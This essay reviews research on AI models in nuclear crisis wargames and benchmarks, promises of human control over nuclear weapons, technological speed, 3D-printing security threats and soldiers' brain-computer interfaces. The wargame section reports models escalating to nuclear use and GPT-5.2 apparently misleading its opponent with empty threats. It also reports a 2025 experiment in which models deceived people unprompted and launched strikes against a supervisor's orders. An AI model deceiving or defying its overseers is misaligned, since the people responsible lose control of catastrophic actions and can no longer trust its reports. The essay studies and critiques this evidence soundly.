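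In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides declared an intention and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

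| Model | Games reaching battlefield nuclear use | Games reaching threats of all-out attack | Games reaching all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached the level of battlefield nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games. In the exception, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, and after a nuclear move, the opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

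GPT-5.2 escalated to battlefield nuclear use in 17 percent of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. In one game with a deadline, it repeatedly did less than it had threatened, then launched a nuclear campaign on turn 19. Its opponent, Gemini, had noted the pattern of empty threats and predicted a conventional move. Geist and Lohn warned that an enemy could mislead an AI by setting false precedents. This game resembles that scenario, although GPT-5.2 may not have planned the deception.

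The results are less alarming than the headlines. Payne's count of battlefield nuclear use includes some threats and warnings, because it covers every action above a certain level. Two of the three all-out wars happened because the game randomly made a model's chosen action more extreme. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that Payne still describes GPT as willing to go to all-out war. The rules also favoured escalation, because the side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and a side with enough territory won. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for robust statistics. The games had no human players for comparison, but Payne cites an earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts.

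*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) offers some evidence that the rules matter. League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The players avoided war, even when one side had extra battlefield nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when one side was explicitly given the goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They also let the players write their own moves instead of choosing from a list, so they cannot tell which difference from Payne's game mattered. If goals cause the escalation, that is only partly reassuring, since a real government would also give its adviser goals.

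A 2025 experiment tested whether models would obey a human supervisor. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises the results for 12 models, which sometimes deceived people without being told to and launched nuclear strikes against the supervisor's commands. Better reasoning did not solve this. Like Payne's, this experiment gave the models the power to act, which an adviser would not have.

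*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing AI as an adviser. The researchers asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios written by experts, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8 to 22 percent of answers. They recommended a threat or a strike in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may reflect the countries' real strategies.

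The contrast with Payne's results is smaller than it looks, because a crisis involves many decisions. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 32 decisions by the two sides. If each decision had an independent 2 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, the chance of at least one strike would be about 48 percent (1 − 0.98³²). That is still far below 95 percent, and the opponents, deadlines and scoring in Payne's games probably explain much of the remaining gap.

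The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, shuffling the order of the options, and a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so a president who asked twice could get very different advice. The inconsistency is also a problem for radical transparency, since an adversary with a copy of such a model could not be sure what it would recommend. Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

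The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, and its multiple-choice format leaves out options such as consulting allies or asking for more information. None of these experiments shows what officials would do with the advice.

### Promises of human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said that people will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, though their wording varies. According to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, the seven are the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan.

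China was slow to commit to human control of nuclear weapons. According to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*, experts told the outlet earlier in 2024 that Beijing avoided direct official statements on the subject. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. Horowitz sees the agreement as evidence that the two rivals share an interest in avoiding accidental war.

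The Soviet system Perimetr shows that human control can mean several things. Soviet leaders reportedly considered a version that would have launched missiles automatically if it could not reach the leadership after an attack. According to Geist and Lohn, they chose one that would give commanders in the field the authority to launch, so a person would still make the decision. Russian media claim that the system still exists and uses some kind of AI. Horowitz notes that experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

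Even if a government promises that people will make nuclear decisions, those people could still follow an AI's advice. The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 went further than most statements by promising to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision. But that human could be an official who passes on the software's recommendation without questioning it. Outsiders would also struggle to check whether an AI adviser was safe. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* notes that there is currently no way to verify whether an advanced model would make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

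## What did the series say about speed, 3D printing and machines in combat?

Nuclear planners have long worried about having only minutes to decide, and in their paper on speed, Bouskill and colleagues extend that worry to government in general. They hypothesise that the present acceleration could be more intense than earlier ones and will bring new security threats, though not equally for every group or place. According to RAND's brochure, the danger multiplies because transport, communication and weapons are all speeding up at once. Democracies may fall behind because making sure that people are represented takes time.

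### Too fast in a crisis, too slow to regulate

This argument combines the risk that leaders will decide too quickly in a crisis with the risk that governments will take too long to regulate a new technology. These problems call for nearly opposite remedies.

In Lee's essay for RAND, Antony Blinken calls speed the biggest change in almost 25 years of government work. During crises, reports arrived by email, phone and text, and a second threat often emerged as soon as officials heard of the first. Blinken recalls a handful of attacks that people immediately called terrorism but turned out to be something else. Blinken thinks the biggest risk is getting it wrong in the rush to react or look strong, so leaders need to pause and check the facts.

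Lee also cites hypersonic missiles, which fly at five times the speed of sound. Their speed is less of a change than it seems, because long-range ballistic missiles have flown much faster since the Cold War, and Petrov had only minutes to judge the alarm in 1983. Public pressure is newer. News of Lee's imagined attack on a consulate reaches Twitter almost at once, while the public did not learn of Petrov's alarm for years.

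The examples of slow regulation are more varied. In 2013, a law student caused a regulatory crisis by posting designs for a 3D-printed gun online. According to Irving's 2019 article for RAND, a trader working from home set off a "flash crash" in 2010 that briefly wiped out nearly $1 trillion in share values. The brochure mentions computer chip flaws that researchers revealed in 2018 and that existed because designers had put processing speed ahead of security.

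The brochure sets four priorities for policymakers:

- Set boundaries for the safe use of fast technologies.
- Prevent the marginalisation of groups that lack access to them.
- Distribute their benefits and costs fairly.
- Use the advantages of speed, such as processing information on a large scale, in policymaking itself.

Two of the four are about fairness, and none would have helped Blinken decide when to wait. The last could increase the nuclear danger if it led officials to rely on software they did not understand.

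### Can anyone test the claim about speed?

Bouskill and colleagues reviewed the literature and held three group discussions. They asked participants to imagine a 2040 in which people own very little, superfast trains run from Los Angeles to San Francisco in under 30 minutes, and brain implants called "iBrains" speed up learning. Most participants thought life would inevitably get faster and feared being left behind if they slowed down. They also worried about privacy, inequality and the loss of traditions and community. The discussions are evidence of how people feel about speed, but they cannot show that speed creates security threats.

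The hypothesis is also hard to disprove, because almost any future would fit the prediction that acceleration "could" be more intense and that its effects will vary. One testable part is whether people adopt new technologies faster than they used to. By RAND's figures, the telephone took 85 years to become a mainstay of life, the car 71, colour television 21, the internet 15 and the smartphone 13.

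These figures only partly support the claim. The big drop came between the car and colour television, long before the digital age. RAND attributes much of the difference to infrastructure, since it took a long time to run a telephone line to every house. 3D printing is a counterexample from Security 2040 itself. RAND lists it among the technologies that could be as ordinary as a mobile phone by 2040, but engineers developed it in the 1980s and most homes still have no 3D printer, so it has already taken longer to spread than colour television did.

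Researchers could test Blinken's claim that speed makes bad decisions more likely by giving teams of officials the same simulated crisis with different deadlines and comparing their choices.

### What could people do with 3D printers?

A 3D printer builds an object layer by layer from a digital design. An intricate shape costs about as much to print as a plain block, which people in the industry call "complexity for free". Engineers replaced 16 components of an air duct in the F-18 fighter with a single printed part. Johnston and colleagues expect printing to spread fastest for products that are complex, customised or needed in remote places, such as aircraft parts, fitted running shoes and tools for astronauts. They think factories will still make toothbrushes and T-shirts more cheaply than printers can.

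One threat is sabotage. Irving's 3D-printing essay describes a 2016 experiment in which university researchers hacked a desktop computer and altered the design of a drone's propeller. The printed propeller looked flawless, but it broke apart after one minute and 43 seconds of flight and the drone crashed. The experiment shows that such an attack is possible, but it may not be easy against an airline, because makers of aircraft parts protect their systems much better than home computer owners do. Members of the same team have since developed software that uses the sound of a printer at work to detect small deviations.

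Johnston and colleagues also worry about printed weapons. Governments control many dangerous goods at the point of sale, which does not work if people can make the goods themselves. Hobbyists have already designed printers that can make most of their own parts, so even background checks on printer buyers might eventually fail. Intelligence agencies find violent groups partly by following their purchases and smuggling routes, and a group that prints its weapons would leave fewer of these traces before an attack.

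Irving writes that the researchers did not expect printed guns to become a major threat, because they tend to be flimsy and factory-made guns are easy to buy. The paper itself includes a stronger warning that printers could increase the risk of mass murder even in the United States, where semi-automatic weapons are widely available. The ease of buying a factory-made gun is also less reassuring than it looks, because a buyer may want a gun that nobody can trace. When police arrested a suspect over the killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive in December 2024, they reported finding a partly 3D-printed pistol. One case cannot show how common such guns are in crime, but it is consistent with what a Californian police captain told Irving, that the danger lies in who chooses to print a gun.

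The third threat is that 3D printing could weaken sanctions. Iran's national airline flew for years with smuggled and improvised parts, and in January 2017 it received its first new Western-made aircraft in decades. Johnston and colleagues argue that a country in Iran's position could print the parts instead, and that North Korea would suffer less from its isolation. This is plausible for spare parts, though the country would still need suitable metals, machines and designs, which other governments could restrict. Printing would also do little against sanctions on banks or oil exports, because it replaces imports but does not bring in foreign money.

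Countries that make more of their own goods would trade less. Johnston and colleagues attribute part of the decline in wars between states since 1945 to trade and international organisations, and they fear that weaker ties would make conflict more likely. Several economists and industry experts at their workshop expected much less change, because shipping has become cheaper and factories already need less labour.

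The researchers doubt that governments can prevent most of this. They would concentrate on rare and dangerous materials and consider requiring printers to mark each product with a unique identifier, which would at least help police after an attack. They also suggest that police could sabotage criminals' printers by corrupting the design files, much as the hackers did to the drone. Limits on the printers themselves could do harm, because a rule that stopped people from printing armed drones at home might also hold back aircraft manufacturers.

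### How much will people print?

The forecasts depend on how widely 3D printing spreads, and the experts disagreed about that. The research team interviewed 11 people in 2017 and held a workshop with 25. Interviewees' estimates of the share of goods that manufacturers would print ranged from 5 to 50 percent in ten years and from 5 to 90 percent in 20.

Even this range is less informative than it looks. According to the questionnaire in the paper's appendix, the team asked what share of consumer goods would "include elements that were 3D printed", so a car with one printed bracket would count. The main text describes the answers as estimates of goods "produced using" 3D printing, which sounds like a much bigger change. Many of the interviewees also worked in the industry and had reason to be optimistic about it.

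The industry's size gives a rough check on the 90 percent figure. Its revenue was about $5.1 billion when the team did its research, after growing nearly 26 percent in 2015. If it kept growing at that rate for 20 years, it would reach roughly $520 billion. That is only about 4 percent of world manufacturing output at the time of the research, which was around $12 trillion a year. Industry revenue is not the same as the value of printed goods, but the comparison makes 90 percent very hard to believe unless the figure includes every product with a small printed part.

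Raoul Leering of the bank ING made the best-known trade projection, estimating in 2017 that 3D printing could eliminate almost a quarter of cross-border trade by 2060. Johnston and colleagues mention in an endnote that this was the conservative case. Leering thought two-fifths of trade could disappear by 2040 if investment doubled every five years.

World trade in goods has grown since then, so any loss to printing has been too small to stop it. One reason may be that a company can print in one place and ship to many. Manufacturers now print nearly all custom-fitted hearing aid shells, for example, yet they still sell hearing aids across borders. Leering's projection depends on people printing close to the buyer, which cheap printing alone does not guarantee. It is too early to rule out a large effect by 2060, but the faster case looks unlikely.

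### The New York workshop and the future of work

Johnston and colleagues also feared that printers, combined with AI and robots, would put many people out of work. The 19 participants in RAND's New York workshop had the same concern about AI in September 2017. Hoehn and colleagues report what they considered the most consequential developments of the next 25 years or so:

| Expected trends | Surprises |
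|---|---|
| Life expectancy rises in many parts of the world | AI displaces a significant part of the labour force |
| Extreme weather becomes more frequent | Advanced gene editing becomes disruptive |
| Technology continues to advance rapidly | Climate change and extreme weather cause mass migration |
| | Changes in climate, energy and population alter the balance of power |

The workshop defined a surprise, or "black swan", as something that people thought impossible and so never considered. The second column does not fit that definition, because economists had been discussing job losses from automation for years. Johnston and colleagues cite a World Economic Forum forecast that AI, robotics, 3D printing and other technologies would eliminate a net five million jobs in 15 major economies. The pandemic that began in 2020 was a real surprise, and it was not among the four listed. It reduced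 life expectancy worldwide for two years, which interrupted one of the expected trends.

The jobs forecast is a poor guide to the workshop's scenario. Johnston and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the losses would come "over the next five years", but the Forum had published the forecast in January 2016 and meant the years to 2020. The 15 economies also had well over a billion workers, so five million jobs were less than half a percent of the total, a far smaller loss than the workshop participants had in mind. By late 2026, AI could do many tasks that take a skilled programmer a day or more, but it had not displaced a large part of the workforce. The participants' scenario remains possible, because employers often change more slowly than technology does and the participants were looking ahead to 2040.

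### Connecting soldiers' brains to machines

The battlefield study examines the problem of speed in combat. Binnendijk and colleagues thank Andrew Parasiliti for support through Security 2040, and a note at the end of their report identifies it as part of the initiative. The report is therefore very likely the result of the battlefield project announced in 2018.

A brain-computer interface can use implanted electrodes or sensors worn outside the skull. Implants give clear signals but require surgery that risks infection and brain damage, while the skull muffles the signals that reach external sensors. A paralysed woman had flown a simulated aircraft with an implant. But most implanted sensors lasted only two to five years, and the equipment was generally too bulky to use outside a laboratory.

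The team held a one-day game in July 2018 with military officers, scientists and engineers to find out what soldiers might do with better interfaces. The players considered two missions in a city. One was to clear a building. The other, set around 2040, was to respond to an ambush and evacuate a casualty while both sides had swarming drones and autonomous weapons. The players received poker chips that stood for different uses of the interface and assigned them to six military functions, such as intelligence and protection. They could leave a function without a chip and rely on ordinary methods. Two RAND analysts then played an adversary looking for weaknesses.

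Players most often chose help with decisions, direct control of machines, and better physical abilities such as sharper hearing. They rarely chose training or mental enhancement, perhaps because the missions were short. Direct communication between brains seemed to offer the greatest change and pose the greatest risk.

Binnendijk and colleagues conclude that the interfaces would probably be useful even to infantry, whom they expected to be the most sceptical users. The game is weak evidence for this. It is better evidence of what soldiers would want from a perfected device than of whether they should have one, because the chips cost nothing and players could choose one without surgery or extra weight. Players also had to assume that the technology worked, though several of their judgements depended on how reliable it would be under fire.

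### Who decides when machines fight?

People may be too slow to direct autonomous weapons, which is one reason to want a brain-computer interface. Some Chinese scholars foresee a "battlefield singularity", in which combat moves faster than people can make decisions. Binnendijk and colleagues suggest that, if those scholars are right, an interface might be the only way to keep people involved. An operator might also control a swarm of drones by thought while keeping both hands free. A 2009 NATO study called the goal of one person controlling several vehicles very ambitious at best.

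But a faster connection does not necessarily make a person think faster. If an operator has one second to approve a strike, an interface that saves the half-second needed to press a button still leaves almost no time to ask whether the target is a civilian. US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Binnendijk and colleagues doubt that a decision made quickly enough for such a battle would leave room for moral judgement. In the building exercise, many players with military experience wanted a human with a rifle to do the shooting, because that person could exercise judgement and be accountable.

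Responsibility could also become harder to assign. If several soldiers and an AI system share their thoughts almost instantly and then kill civilians, investigators may be unable to work out who made the decision. An implant that altered fear or aggression would make this harder still, and so would an enemy who hacked the implant. Simpler attacks are more likely in the near term. An enemy might jam the brain's electrical signals, which are very weak, and a helmet that blocked the jamming could be heavy and restrict the soldier's view.

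The team recommends running more games, testing thoroughly away from combat, and starting with medical uses and devices that do not need surgery. Soldiers may find it hard to refuse a device their commanders want them to use, so the team also suggests a way to object outside the chain of command.
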